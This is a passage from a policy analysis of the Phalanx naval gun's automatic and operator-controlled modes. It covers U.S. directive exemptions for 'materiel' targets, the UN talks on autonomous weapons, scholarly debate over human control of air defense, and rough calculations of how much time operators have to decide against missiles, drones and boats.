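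Phalanx has to rely on the exemption for local defense, which limits what an autonomous weapon may select and engage. Since an operator selects the targets in the surface mode, the sensible reading is that the limit applies only to the automatic mode. Otherwise, adding a mode with more human control could make the gun lose its exemption.

### Crewed aircraft in the automatic target set

The directive's limits on targets raise a question about Phalanx's existing automatic mode. Missiles were the reason for that mode, but they were never its only permitted targets. Both U.S. Navy fact files include aircraft among its automatic targets. Some fast military aircraft now fly without a crew, but nearly all had at least a pilot aboard when the gun entered service in 1980.

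This weakens the claim that people accepted automatic fire because it would never be aimed at anyone. The other conditions still apply reasonably well to an attacking jet. It gives the ship's crew little time, it has to come close before the gun will fire, and it is military equipment whose aircrew are lawful targets in war. Civilian jets can fly as fast as many military ones, but they seldom fly low and straight at a warship.

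The presence of a pilot still affected how captains used the gun. Officially, the automatic mode's targets included crewed aircraft, but at least one captain, Brindel of the Stark, normally kept the gun in manual because of the risk to friendly aircraft. The absence of people therefore mattered less to whether the gun had an automatic mode than to whether captains felt safe with it on.

### Is a crewed boat a "materiel" target?

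If the Navy wanted the automatic mode to fire at boats as well, the 2023 directive would require senior officials to review the modified weapon, unless they had already approved it or its intended use fell within an exemption. The gun would still be operator-supervised and would still defend a ship with people aboard. A single boat might or might not count as a time-critical attack, but a swarm of boats is close to the ordinary meaning of a saturation attack. The exemption would therefore depend largely on whether a boat with a crew is a materiel target.

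For the meaning of "materiel", the directive refers to the Pentagon's general military dictionary. In ordinary military usage, the word means equipment and supplies, as opposed to personnel. On one reading, a boat is equipment whether or not anyone is in it, and the gun would select it by its motion or shape without searching for people. The directive gives this reading some support by listing tanks, aircraft and vessels as examples of targets without separating them from their crews. The 2012 wording permits a similar argument, because selecting a boat is not obviously the same as "selecting humans as targets".

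On the other reading, the exemption is meant to keep machines from deciding to kill people, so it does not cover a crewed boat. This is more persuasive for a small open boat than for a large ship, because one of the few ways Phalanx's solid rounds can stop a speedboat is by hitting the driver. It would be odd for a rule to forbid the gun from selecting the driver but let it select the boat, when the effect is nearly the same. In Breaking Defense, Kallenborn says the new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles applies to weapons that target equipment, not personnel. His summary shows that "materiel" excludes personnel, but not whether the exemption covers equipment with people inside.

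The drafting history is inconclusive. In the 2012 directive, the local-defense exemption excluded only humans as targets, while a separate exemption for non-lethal weapons, such as some forms of electronic attack, already used the phrase "materiel targets". If the drafters meant different things by the two phrases, the change to "materiel" in 2023 may have narrowed the local-defense exemption. They may equally have wanted to use one phrase throughout.

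The gun's use against aircraft favors the first reading. If having a crew means a vehicle is not "materiel", the exemption does not cover automatic mode when the Navy intends it to engage crewed jets, and Phalanx would need senior approval for something it has done since 1980. The Pentagon is unlikely to have wanted that, since the exemption otherwise fits the gun so well. If a crewed jet is materiel, it is hard to see why a crewed naval patrol boat would not be.

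A fishing boat, however, isn't military equipment in the ordinary sense, even if attackers have filled it with explosives. The word "materiel" may therefore exclude civilian craft from the exemption. But a gun that selected boats by their motion couldn't distinguish civilian craft from military ones, and the exclusion would have no practical effect unless the weapon could do so.

The choice between these readings would determine who makes the decision. If officials concluded that the exemption covered crewed boats, they could approve the change through the ordinary acquisition process, though the directive calls for them to document that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding. On the narrower reading, the proposal would go to the three senior officials, who would have to consider the risk to bystanders explicitly, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived the review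 because of urgent military need. The directive also bars commanders in the field from letting their forces use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The U.S. directive governs only U.S. forces. Governments have tried to write international rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Phalanx in automatic mode would fit the usual description, which is a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention in those functions.

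The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty that would prohibit only those autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and would restrict the development and use of the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC restated this position on 21 November 2026. Similarly, Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and would regulate others.

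Both proposals would probably allow automatic fire at a missile, because the target is an object and the crew knows the rules by which the gun selects it. A crewed boat would raise the difficulty with "materiel" again in another form, because a lawyer could argue that a gun aimed at a boat does not target the people aboard "directly". A treaty could avoid this problem by listing the kinds of object that an autonomous weapon may attack. For example, it could allow automatic fire only at objects without people aboard, or only at objects that are military by nature. Of these two limits, only the first would prevent Phalanx from firing automatically at a crewed fighter jet.

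Governments are still some way from a decision. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it should be legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding text, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, an Afghan news report drawing on Reuters. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and because the convention works by consensus, even one participating country can block a decision.

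The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed to a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee had approved the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations. But support in the General Assembly does not bind the convention, where the main military powers can withhold their agreement.

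The Navy is not currently bound by any treaty specific to automatic guns, but the existing law of war requires it to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties are fairly easy to meet when firing at a missile over open water, but harder when firing at a boat in a busy strait.

### How the targets compare

The law of war allows an attack on an object that contributes to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. An anti-ship missile is military by nature wherever it is, but a fishing boat becomes a military target when someone uses it for an attack. An automatic weapon can't detect that change from the type of boat alone.

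The table compares the main kinds of Phalanx target by this distinction, by whether they have people aboard, and by whether they have civilian lookalikes. The entries are broad judgments about typical cases. "Lookalikes" means civilian objects that a Phalanx crew could mistake for the target on radar or a thermal camera at the ranges where they have to decide whether to fire. A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself on its target, so it is a munition, like a missile.

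| Target | People aboard | Civilian lookalikes | Military nature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-ship missile | No | Almost none | Always |
| Jet aircraft | Usually | Some; airliners and business jets can match its speed but rarely its flight path | Yes, for combat aircraft |
| Helicopter | Usually | Many; rescue, police and offshore transport | Yes, for military models; otherwise depends on use |
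| Crewed boat | Yes | Many; fishing boats, ferries and pleasure craft | Yes, for naval craft; otherwise depends on use |
| Uncrewed boat | No | Many; crewed speedboats and civilian survey craft | Yes, if built for military use; a converted civilian boat depends on use |
| One-way attack drone | No | Some; light aircraft and larger civilian drones | Yes, if built as a munition; a converted civilian drone depends on use |
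| Surveillance drone | No | Many; commercial drones with cameras | Yes, for military models; otherwise depends on use |

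## Three views of the wider target set

Navies accepted automatic fire at missiles for reasons that apply poorly to boats, helicopters and many drones. In Block 1B, the same gun fires at both groups of targets, but an operator decides whether to fire at the slower ones. Defenders of the upgrade can argue that this division is consistent with the original reasons, while critics can argue that it gradually weakens them. People may also have misdescribed those reasons from the start, since the Navy always intended the automatic mode for crewed aircraft as well as missiles.

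Most published arguments are about air defense in general or weapons that do not exist yet, so applying them to Block 1B requires some inference.

### Control follows the target

The case for the upgrade starts with the idea that a weapon has no single level of autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, argue that calling a machine autonomous means little without naming the task. They separate three things that people often confuse: how a person and a machine share control, how complex the machine is, and what kind of decision it makes. A toaster and a land mine both run on simple switches without supervision, but their risks are very different. A self-driving car steers itself, but its passenger still chooses the destination.

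Paul Scharre also led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He and Michael Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire by themselves under human supervision. They say the weapons have this capability because operators can have too little time to fire them manually.

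The next step is a reconstruction. If lack of time justifies letting the computer decide, that justification does not apply when there is time. A boat usually takes longer to arrive than a missile, and its purpose is harder to judge. The Navy therefore gave the decision about boats to an operator with a camera and left missiles to the computer. On this argument, the Navy applied its old reasoning in Block 1B and reached a different answer because the targets were different.

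A British official has defended a similar division. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that a human assesses every target in UK operations and authorizes every release of weapons. He said a human also acquires the targets, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, and that even then a human must authorize the release (quoted in Bode and Watts, *Meaning-less Human Control*, 2021). His claim about authorization is accurate for Phalanx's manual air mode, but it is true of the automatic mode only if switching the gun to automatic counts as authorizing every shot that follows.

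Dividing control by target avoids the problems of a single rule for all targets. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101*, by the Washington think tank Third Way, points out that requiring operators to fire every autonomous weapon manually would fail for missile defenses like Phalanx. Automatic fire at everything would let the computer choose among boats that it can't tell apart.

The best reply is that the principle settles only some cases. It assumes that operators have more time when there is more doubt, so that a target is either fast and obvious or slow and ambiguous, whereas the table treats time and doubt separately.

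| | Little doubt about the target | Much doubt about the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Little time** | Missile over open sea: the machine decides | Unidentified aircraft approaching a ship in combat: no clear answer |
| **Enough time** | Enemy warship in plain view: a person can decide at little cost | Fishing boat on a converging course: a person decides |

Third Way cites Iran Air Flight 655, the worst known example of the top right-hand case, as a caution about human review. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at long range. According to Bode and Watts, the airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47 and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. All 290 people on the airliner died.

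The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain heard that it was descending, although the ship's own displays showed it climbing. He did not know that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a U.S. Navy jet landing on a carrier. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data but held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like an attacker.

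The Pentagon's investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed. It could not determine an aircraft's type, so people had to. Block 1B divides the work in much the same way, with a machine that tracks and a person who identifies. The disaster shows that leaving a decision to a person protects bystanders only if that person has good information and enough time to check it. It does not show that a computer would have chosen better, and the captain of the Sides chose correctly.

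### Practice can wear control down

Bode and Watts, two scholars of international relations, are much less confident in the human role. They call human control over air defense "meaningless" in two senses. An operator may be unable to deliberate about a particular target because the system is too fast, too complex or too demanding. Successive upgrades may also automate more of the work, gradually making human control less meaningful.

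Their evidence comes from a catalogue of 28 air defense systems, including Phalanx, and from five failures studied in detail. These are the shootdowns of Flight 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020, and two incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missiles hit friendly jets. The catalogue includes five short-range systems, such as the Dutch-made Goalkeeper gun, that reportedly need only about six seconds in automatic mode to go from detecting a target to engaging it. Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate in that time.

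The closest parallel to a wider target set is the Patriot, a long-range missile system that the U.S. Army fielded in the mid-1980s. Its maker added the ability to engage ballistic missiles shortly before the 1991 Gulf War. To cope with those missiles, the Army used the automatic mode in that war and again in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Between the wars, the Army became so confident in the automation that it reduced the crews' training and experience.

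In March and April 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world but should have been specific to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado also failed to answer the coded query that identifies friendly aircraft. A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had learned to trust the system.

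The Army had adapted its procedures to very fast targets, and the crews of slower aircraft suffered as a result. Phalanx was assigned its targets in the opposite order, missiles first and boats later, but the same problem could arise if sailors who had learned to trust the gun against missiles also trusted it against boats. The risk is probably smaller in the surface mode than it was with the Patriot, because the Navy does not describe any computer recommendation in that mode for an operator to trust.

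Bode and Watts are most concerned with the effects of routine, trouble-free use. They define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate, and argue that norms can form through practice, without anyone stating or debating them. States bought weapons that gave operators little more than a veto lasting a few seconds, used them for decades, and came to treat that degree of human control as normal, though no conference had decided it was enough. In a 2023 article, which HCSS (2025) cites, Bode distinguishes "practice-based" from "public-deliberative" normativity.

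A legal requirement for human control may not prevent this. Since 1987, U.S. law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defense uses lethal fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the Army, thinks the law has had little effect. Bode and Watts cite his view that the Army can satisfy the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the console.

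The definition of an autonomous weapon can also keep existing weapons out of the debate. British military doctrine, since withdrawn, reserved "autonomous" for machines that understand "higher-level intent", and described Phalanx as automated. Scharre and Horowitz argue that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, so a definition that includes many existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. Bode and Watts think it is a mistake to concentrate on future weapons, because militaries have already worked out with existing ones how little human control they will accept.

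Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, also treats weapons like Phalanx as a step toward autonomy. It classes them as "automatic weapons defense systems", which sense an incoming munition and respond by themselves. It judges them less dangerous to civilians than other weapons because they are stationary, defensive and designed to destroy munitions. It still questions the supervision, citing the analyst Peter Singer's estimate that an operator may have half a second to override the land-based version of Phalanx. People also tend to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong (automation bias).

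Human Rights Watch borrows its distinction between automatic and autonomous machines from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. An automatic machine, such as a robot arm painting cars, follows a programmed sequence in a structured environment, while an autonomous one works in an open, unstructured environment. The distinction is useful to critics of the wider target set, though Human Rights Watch does not apply it to boats. A missile over open sea is about as structured a problem as naval combat offers. A gun that is automatic against missiles would become autonomous if it used the same kind of rules to choose among boats in a harbor approach full of small craft, which is not a structured environment.

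*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, argues that autonomy in itself is not the most urgent issue, and that militaries now use AI in a wider range of settings than they used older, more bounded autonomous systems. Phalanx is one of those older systems, and its automatic mode relies on fixed rules, but the Navy has also widened the range of settings in which it uses the gun.

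The critics' last argument, as reconstructed here, is that changing a mode is easier than building a new weapon. Block 1B can already track and hit a boat, so automatic fire at boats might need only new software and permission to use it. The difference between human-approved and automatic fire can be small in other weapons too. According to Human Rights Watch, South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun needed a human command to fire, yet an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes a similar possibility with loitering munitions, which search an area for a target and then attack it. People usually approve these attacks, but some of the weapons may be able to attack without approval.

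U.S. policy does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls that requirement a myth, although officials and analysts often cite it.

### How well the erosion argument fits Phalanx

The best reply to Bode and Watts's argument comes from the five-step scale of human control they use, which is based on Sharkey's work. At the first and highest level, people deliberate about a specific target before they attack. At the second, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person has only a limited time to veto the program's choice. At the fifth, nobody is involved.

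Phalanx's automatic mode belongs on the fourth step and its manual air mode on the third. The surface mode belongs at the top, or on the second step if the video tracker lets the operator choose among objects. By this measure, Block 1B gave people more control over the added targets than over the original ones, which does not fit the general decline that Bode and Watts describe.

They also acknowledge that a camera can help. They quote the maker of the Crotale, a French short-range missile system, on the advantage of an infrared picture over a radar screen, which shows that something is there but not what it is. Block 1B gave the Phalanx the same kind of picture. The company was describing its own product, but its basic point about radar is sound.

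The evidence is also limited because Bode and Watts studied failures, which show how human control breaks down but not how often it works. All five cases involved guided missiles fired at aircraft, and none involved a Phalanx or a boat. The closest Phalanx case, the Yugiri accident, supports their doubts about approving a machine's choice, so it is more relevant to the manual air mode than to the surface mode.

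Watts later put the argument more cautiously in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023. He mentions the Block 1B guns on Royal Navy ships and repeats that existing weapons have shaped ideas of appropriate control, but he now writes that operators "appear" to have lost awareness of the situation "on certain occasions". This fits the evidence better than the claim that human control has become meaningless.

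The prediction that modes will drift also has no confirmed example in Phalanx. The wording of the Navy's 2021 fact file is some evidence of restraint, though a software change might not appear there.

### The original bargain included aircraft

The first two arguments depend on the assumption that people accepted the automatic mode because it fired only at missiles. The third argument, also a reconstruction, is that this assumption is wrong. It is based on a mismatch between how people describe Phalanx and the Navy's list of its automatic targets, which includes aircraft.

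Campaigners' own texts show the mismatch between the category and the gun's targets. Human Rights Watch defines its category by incoming munitions, but one of its examples is Phalanx, which it says also fires at "threatening aircraft". It adds in the same passage that newer models defend against small gunboats and helicopters, but doesn't mention that an operator picks those targets. A year later, Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its category to the Pentagon's exemption for local defense and described both as intended for use against "materiel targets".

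In 2020, according to Bode and Watts, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots similarly said that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. It gave three reasons: the weapons work within tight limits in fairly controlled environments, they target munitions and not people, and a human can override them. The second reason is incomplete because Phalanx can fire automatically at a crewed jet. Lord Astor's description of Phalanx as a defensive "anti-materiel" system also leaves out the pilot.

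Someone who wanted to excuse the wider target set could argue that if navies and even some of their critics tolerated a gun that could kill a pilot without an order, they can hardly object to one that needs an order before it kills the crew of a boat. The argument could even extend to automatic fire at boats, on the grounds that the presence of people never ruled out firing without an order.

The more modest claim is persuasive, because the surface mode does require more human involvement than the automatic mode does against a jet. The stronger claim fails because accepting one exception doesn't commit anyone to accepting another, and far more harmless craft resemble an attacking boat than an attacking jet. It is also unclear to what extent anyone knowingly accepted automatic fire at pilots. Some campaigners seem, from their descriptions, to have overlooked it.

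The same facts can support the opposite conclusion, that people should not have accepted the original automatic mode. If the public case for the gun was that it shot only at munitions, nobody had properly defended its use against aircraft. Bode and Watts come close to this position when they object that people treat air defense as unproblematic despite the airliners and friendly jets it has destroyed. A critic could demand that navies restrict the automatic mode to missiles before anyone discusses boats.

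That demand would be hard to meet with Phalanx, which can't reliably tell a fast jet from a missile. A navy could still keep the gun in manual whenever friendly or civilian aircraft were nearby, at some risk to the ship. Defenders can also reply that an attacking jet meets the other conditions for automatic fire reasonably well. Their case therefore still holds after the correction, but they can no longer claim that nobody is aboard.

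### Time, identification and the line between modes

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much time the operator has. The defense of the upgrade holds only if the operator facing a boat or slow aircraft has enough time to choose a target and, if necessary, reconsider. Bode and Watts warn that when events move too fast, a required approval can become a brief chance to veto. If lack of time justified firing at piloted aircraft without an order in the past, navies could make a similar argument for removing the operator from the decision when a boat attack leaves equally little time.

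The answer would still depend on how well targets can be identified. An operator who cannot tell an attacker from a fishing boat adds delay without protecting the fishermen, and a computer may only make the same mistake faster. The Navy was right to put a person in charge of these targets if the camera gives the operator a real advantage over rules based on motion. Otherwise, the surface mode resembles the arrangement on the Vincennes, where the person who made the final decision was mistaken about what was approaching.

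The views also differ on how firm the line is between the surface mode and the automatic mode. Defenders treat operator control as a fixed part of how Phalanx engages boats, while critics treat it as a setting that a navy could change under pressure. Outsiders cannot easily determine who is right because, as Watts concedes, open sources generally do not allow anyone to verify the operator's role in authorizing a strike. He asks the British government to publish more about how people and machines share the work. As a possible model, he suggests a US presentation to the UN expert group that explained what C-RAM, the land-based version of Phalanx, does and what its operators do.

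## Whether an operator has time to decide

The Navy has not published how long its operators take to choose a target and order fire, so outsiders must judge from speeds and distances whether the operators have enough time.

### A single target

The calculation divides a target's approach into two stretches. The first runs from 5 nautical miles (9,260 m), where the gun's tracking radar takes over in automatic mode, to 1,490 m, the older standard round's maximum effective range according to NavWeaps. The operator can watch and think during this stretch, but firing would probably waste ammunition. The second, the firing zone, runs from 1,490 m to 300 m, the gun's inner limit according to the National Research Council.

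The assumed speeds are 300 m per second for a sea-skimming missile, 50 m per second for a propeller-driven attack drone, and 45 knots, or about 23 m per second, for a fast boat. Each target is assumed to head straight for the ship at a constant speed, and the ship's own movement is ignored.

| Target | From 5 nautical miles to 1,490 m | From 1,490 m to 300 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile | 26 seconds | 4 seconds |
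| Drone | 155 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Boat | 336 seconds | 51 seconds |

The missile figures agree with the Navy's original reason for an automatic gun and with an estimate in DOT&E's *Ship Self Defense System (SSDS)*, part of its annual report for fiscal year 1997. By that estimate, about a minute or less typically passes between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it, and in that time the crew has to track and assess the missile as well as decide whether to engage. SSDS links a ship's radars to its weapons, and can either show operators a "recommend engage" display or fire by itself. The Navy planned a software change that would make operators acknowledge any discrepancy in a target's identification, which would be a sensible check but would leave less time for the decision.

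An operator has much longer with a boat, more than five and a half minutes before it enters the firing zone. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that the operator starts to assess the boat at 5 nautical miles. A camera 15 m above the water can see the surface out to about 14 km, but a boat 3 m wide, seen head-on at 5 nautical miles, spans only about 0.02 degrees, less than a twentieth of the width of the full Moon. Magnification helps, though haze and spray can spoil the picture. If the operator can't tell what the target is until it is 3 km away, the time left before it enters the firing zone falls to about 65 seconds for the boat and 30 seconds for the drone.

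A boat can further shorten the operator's time to decide by looking harmless. Suppose it passes one nautical mile from the ship, as ordinary traffic might in a strait, and then turns toward it. The boat reaches the firing zone about 16 seconds after turning and the 300 m line after about 67 seconds. The operator may have watched it for ten minutes before the turn, but the evidence of an attack begins only then. A boat armed with rockets may not need to come that close, so the deadline could be even earlier.

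Drones are less likely to surprise a ship in open water, where its large radars can detect them far beyond the gun's range. In CBS News' *USS Carney returns from a Middle East deployment unlike any other*, the destroyer's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, recalls that his ship detected its first one-way attack drone 60 or 70 miles away. At 50 m per second, a drone needs more than half an hour to fly that far. The crew could have identified it long before a Phalanx operator needed to act.

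Robertson was more worried about ballistic missiles, which he said left his sailors 15 to 30 seconds to engage. He said the computer worked out the missile's path, but "the humans have to push the buttons". He also had to make sure that the computer was tracking a real target, in a region full of airliners. Those engagements used longer-range weapons, but they show that a trained crew can still make a human decision when the whole sequence lasts less than half a minute, though not how carefully people can judge an ambiguous target in that time.

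### Several targets at once

A group attack is harder because targets have to wait for the operator. Suppose several attackers cross the 1,490 m line together, all within reach of one mount. A single operator takes 10 seconds over each, 7 to choose it, start the tracker and order fire, and 3 for the burst. Every burst succeeds, and the operator has to finish with each target before it reaches 300 m. The number of targets the operator can handle is then

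(outer range − inner range) ÷ (speed × seconds per target), rounded down.

For drones this is 1,190 ÷ (50 × 10), or two. For boats it is five, and for missiles it is zero.

The 10 seconds are an assumption, and no measured time for the surface mode appears to be public. The table shows how the answer changes when this and the other assumptions are varied one at a time.

| Assumption | Missiles | Drones | Boats |
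| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case: 10 seconds per target, firing zone from 1,490 m to 300 m | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 seconds per target | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 seconds per target, with identification finished beforehand | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 seconds per target, with no operator | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Inner limit of 500 m | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Outer limit of 2,000 m | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Outer limit of 750 m | 0 | 0 | 1 |

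The range limits matter about as much as the operator's speed. The gun is less effective inside 500 m, and a cautious captain would want to stop an explosive boat well before 300 m. NavWeaps reports that the newer Mark 244 round has a longer effective range but doesn't give a figure, so the 2,000 m row is a guess. The 750 m row covers the possibility that a small drone is harder to hit than a missile and so has to be closer before the gun fires.

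The zeros for missiles, which Phalanx was built to shoot down, result from two assumptions in the calculation. The first is that the gun opens fire at 1,490 m. In automatic mode it opens fire at around 2 nautical miles, which gives it about 11 seconds before the missile reaches 300 m. The second is that each target must get a full 3-second burst inside the zone. A missile crosses the zone in 3.97 seconds, just short of the 4 seconds in the no-operator row.

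The assumption that every burst works is generous. If, for illustration, each burst had an even chance of stopping a boat, five bursts would stop two or three boats on average, and the chance of stopping all five with one burst each would be about 3 percent. An operator also has to see whether a burst has worked before moving to the next boat. At 1,490 m the last rounds take at least 1.3 seconds to arrive, and a damaged boat may keep coming for a while.

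A ship with two mounts could handle twice as many attackers, but only if each mount has its own operator and the attackers split evenly between the mounts. A group that approaches from one side may face only one gun. The crew also has to keep the two operators from picking the same boat, which takes time.

Spacing between attackers helps the operator more than a second gun would. Boats that arrive one behind another, at least 230 m apart, reach the firing zone at least 10 seconds apart, so a single operator could in principle deal with each in turn. Drones would need to be at least 500 m apart. The attackers' best plan is therefore to arrive together, which is hard to arrange when boats of different speeds start from different places.

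### Identification beforehand, and the magazine

The 5-second row is the most favorable realistic case for the operator. It assumes that the crew has already decided which targets are hostile and the captain has given permission to fire. The operator then needs about 2 seconds to move to the next target and order fire, and the burst takes 3 seconds. The number of drones rises from two to four, and the number of boats from five to ten.

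Ten boats would also nearly empty the magazine. At the Navy's rate of 3,000 rounds a minute for such targets, a 3-second burst uses 150 of the gun's 1,550 rounds, so a full magazine is enough for ten bursts, with 50 rounds left. NavWeaps associates the 3,000 rate with the hydraulic gun drive of earlier versions and gives 4,500 rounds a minute for Block 1B. At that rate, each burst uses 225 rounds and a full magazine is enough for six. The Navy is the better authority on its current gun, but the difference is large enough to change which limit matters most.

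Burst length matters as much. With 100-round bursts, the magazine would not run out even against ten boats, though each burst would be less likely to stop one. A full magazine holds only three of the 500-round bursts that the National Research Council mentions. (The council lists five, which would need 2,500 rounds.) Bursts that long make sense against a missile but would waste ammunition against a group of boats.

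The crew probably can't reload during an attack. Reloading the original Block 0 from boxes of ammunition takes 10 to 30 minutes, according to NavWeaps, and a boat at 45 knots covers more than 7 nautical miles in 10 minutes. Later versions use a preloaded cart, which is presumably quicker.

Whether the limit is the operator, the gun or the ammunition therefore depends on the attack. If an unidentified group arrives together, the limit is the operator, who runs out of time after five boats with about half the ammunition left. If the crew has identified the boats beforehand, the limit is the ammunition, at ten boats or perhaps six. Ammunition is also the limit when a long line of boats arrives one at a time. Drones arriving in a single rush cross the firing zone too fast for the gun to use all its ammunition. Once the crew has identified them, the limit is mainly how fast the gun can turn, fire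 and move to the next target.

If the targets have already been identified, taking the operator out of the sequence and firing automatically would let the gun engage five drones instead of four. It would make no difference to the number of boats, because the gun has ammunition for ten at most. Against an unidentified group, automatic fire would raise the number of drones from two to five, but most of that gain comes from skipping identification, which was the reason for having an operator. Earlier identification would provide nearly all of the same benefit against boats and drones while keeping the operator in the sequence.

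But the crew can't always identify targets early. They can identify a drone from a radar track that began 60 miles away, but they may know what kind of boat is approaching without knowing what the people aboard intend. In crowded water, the 5-second case may therefore apply to drones but not to boats, even though boats are slower.

### What the swarm studies modeled

*UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, simulated an attack by eight explosive drones on a lone destroyer approaching a foreign port. Four were Harpies, which home in on a ship's radar, and four were radio-controlled aircraft that anyone could build from commercial parts. In the scenario, lookouts on a mountain spot the ship, and a team on a fishing boat takes over the radio-controlled drones when they fly out of range of their launch site. All eight drones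 attack at the same time, flying at about 69 m per second.

The model was an Excel spreadsheet with three rings of defense. The ship had a 40 percent chance of detecting each drone at 1,000 m, 50 percent at 500 m if it had missed the drone earlier, and 60 percent at 250 m. Two Phalanx mounts engaged detected drones between 750 and 250 m. Each firing cycle had a 20 percent chance of destroying a drone in the outer half of that band and a 30 percent chance in the inner half. Machine guns covered the last 500 m, and any drone that survived had a 90 percent chance of hitting the ship.

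Over 500 runs, an average of 3.82 drones hit the destroyer. Two more Phalanx mounts cut the average to 2.50, the largest improvement from any single change the team tested. Adding jammers against the radio-controlled drones then reduced it to 1.56, and decoys for the Harpies to 1.12. Jamming and decoys don't require an operator to aim at drones one at a time, so they also leave fewer targets for the gun to engage.

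The exact figures deserve little weight. Balbuena and colleagues describe their inputs as placeholders, which they drew from public data and their own assumptions to keep the work unclassified. They left out the ship's Standard missiles and 5-inch gun, partly because they assumed the ship would detect the drones too late to use them. But the Carney detected a drone at 60 or 70 miles, though small aircraft flying low near a coast may be much harder to find.

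The model includes no separate time for a human decision, which is its main problem for operator control. Its firing cycle covers acquiring a target, shooting, checking the result and moving to the next target. The whole cycle takes 1.25 seconds in the list of inputs, but the later runs that vary the inputs start from 0.5 seconds. A sailor could hardly choose a target on a camera and order fire in either time. The study says that engagement orders may come from an operator or from preset criteria in an automatic mode, but neither adds a delay in the simulation.

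A delay would change the results considerably. At 69 m per second, a drone crosses the 500 m band in about 7 seconds. An operator who needed 10 seconds for each drone, and could start only when it entered the band, would stop none of them with Phalanx. The simulation therefore applies to a gun that fires automatically, or to one whose operator has approved the targets in advance.

The missing delay also affects one of the study's main conclusions. The team found that better weapons reduced the number of hits more than better sensors did, and so stopped looking at ways to detect drones earlier. In the model, detection only makes a drone available to shoot at, but a real operator also needs time after detection to decide. Detecting drones a few kilometers further out might therefore help a real ship much more than the spreadsheet shows.

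Later work has moved toward other weapons. Taylor (2021) studied how a shipboard laser should engage mixed swarms and proposed five strategies for two scenarios. A laser does not run out of shells, but it has to hold its beam on each target long enough to damage it, so it also has to engage targets one at a time.

The order of engagement matters for a Phalanx operator too. Suppose two drones and three boats cross the 1,490 m line together, and each takes 10 seconds to engage. If the operator engages the drones first, both are destroyed after 20 seconds, with about 4 seconds to spare, and the last boat is destroyed after 50 seconds, just before it reaches 300 m. If the operator starts with the boats, both drones get through. To choose the right order, the operator has to know every target's speed and distance, and a thermal camera alone provides neither. A computer that ranked the targets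 would save time without deciding which were hostile, though the operator might come to follow its ranking without checking.

### Phalanx in combat since 2024

In the clearest recent case, on 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx in the Red Sea region to destroy an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Ziezulewicz (2024), in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, attributed this account to a senior defense official, who declined to explain why the ship had relied on its gun when it also carried longer-range weapons.

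At 300 m per second, a missile covers a nautical mile in about 6 seconds, so the gun was more likely in automatic mode, although the report does not specify the mode. The crew could have used manual air mode and approved the engagement when the missile was further away. The case confirms that Phalanx can work against a missile in combat, but it provides no evidence of how operators handle boats or drones.

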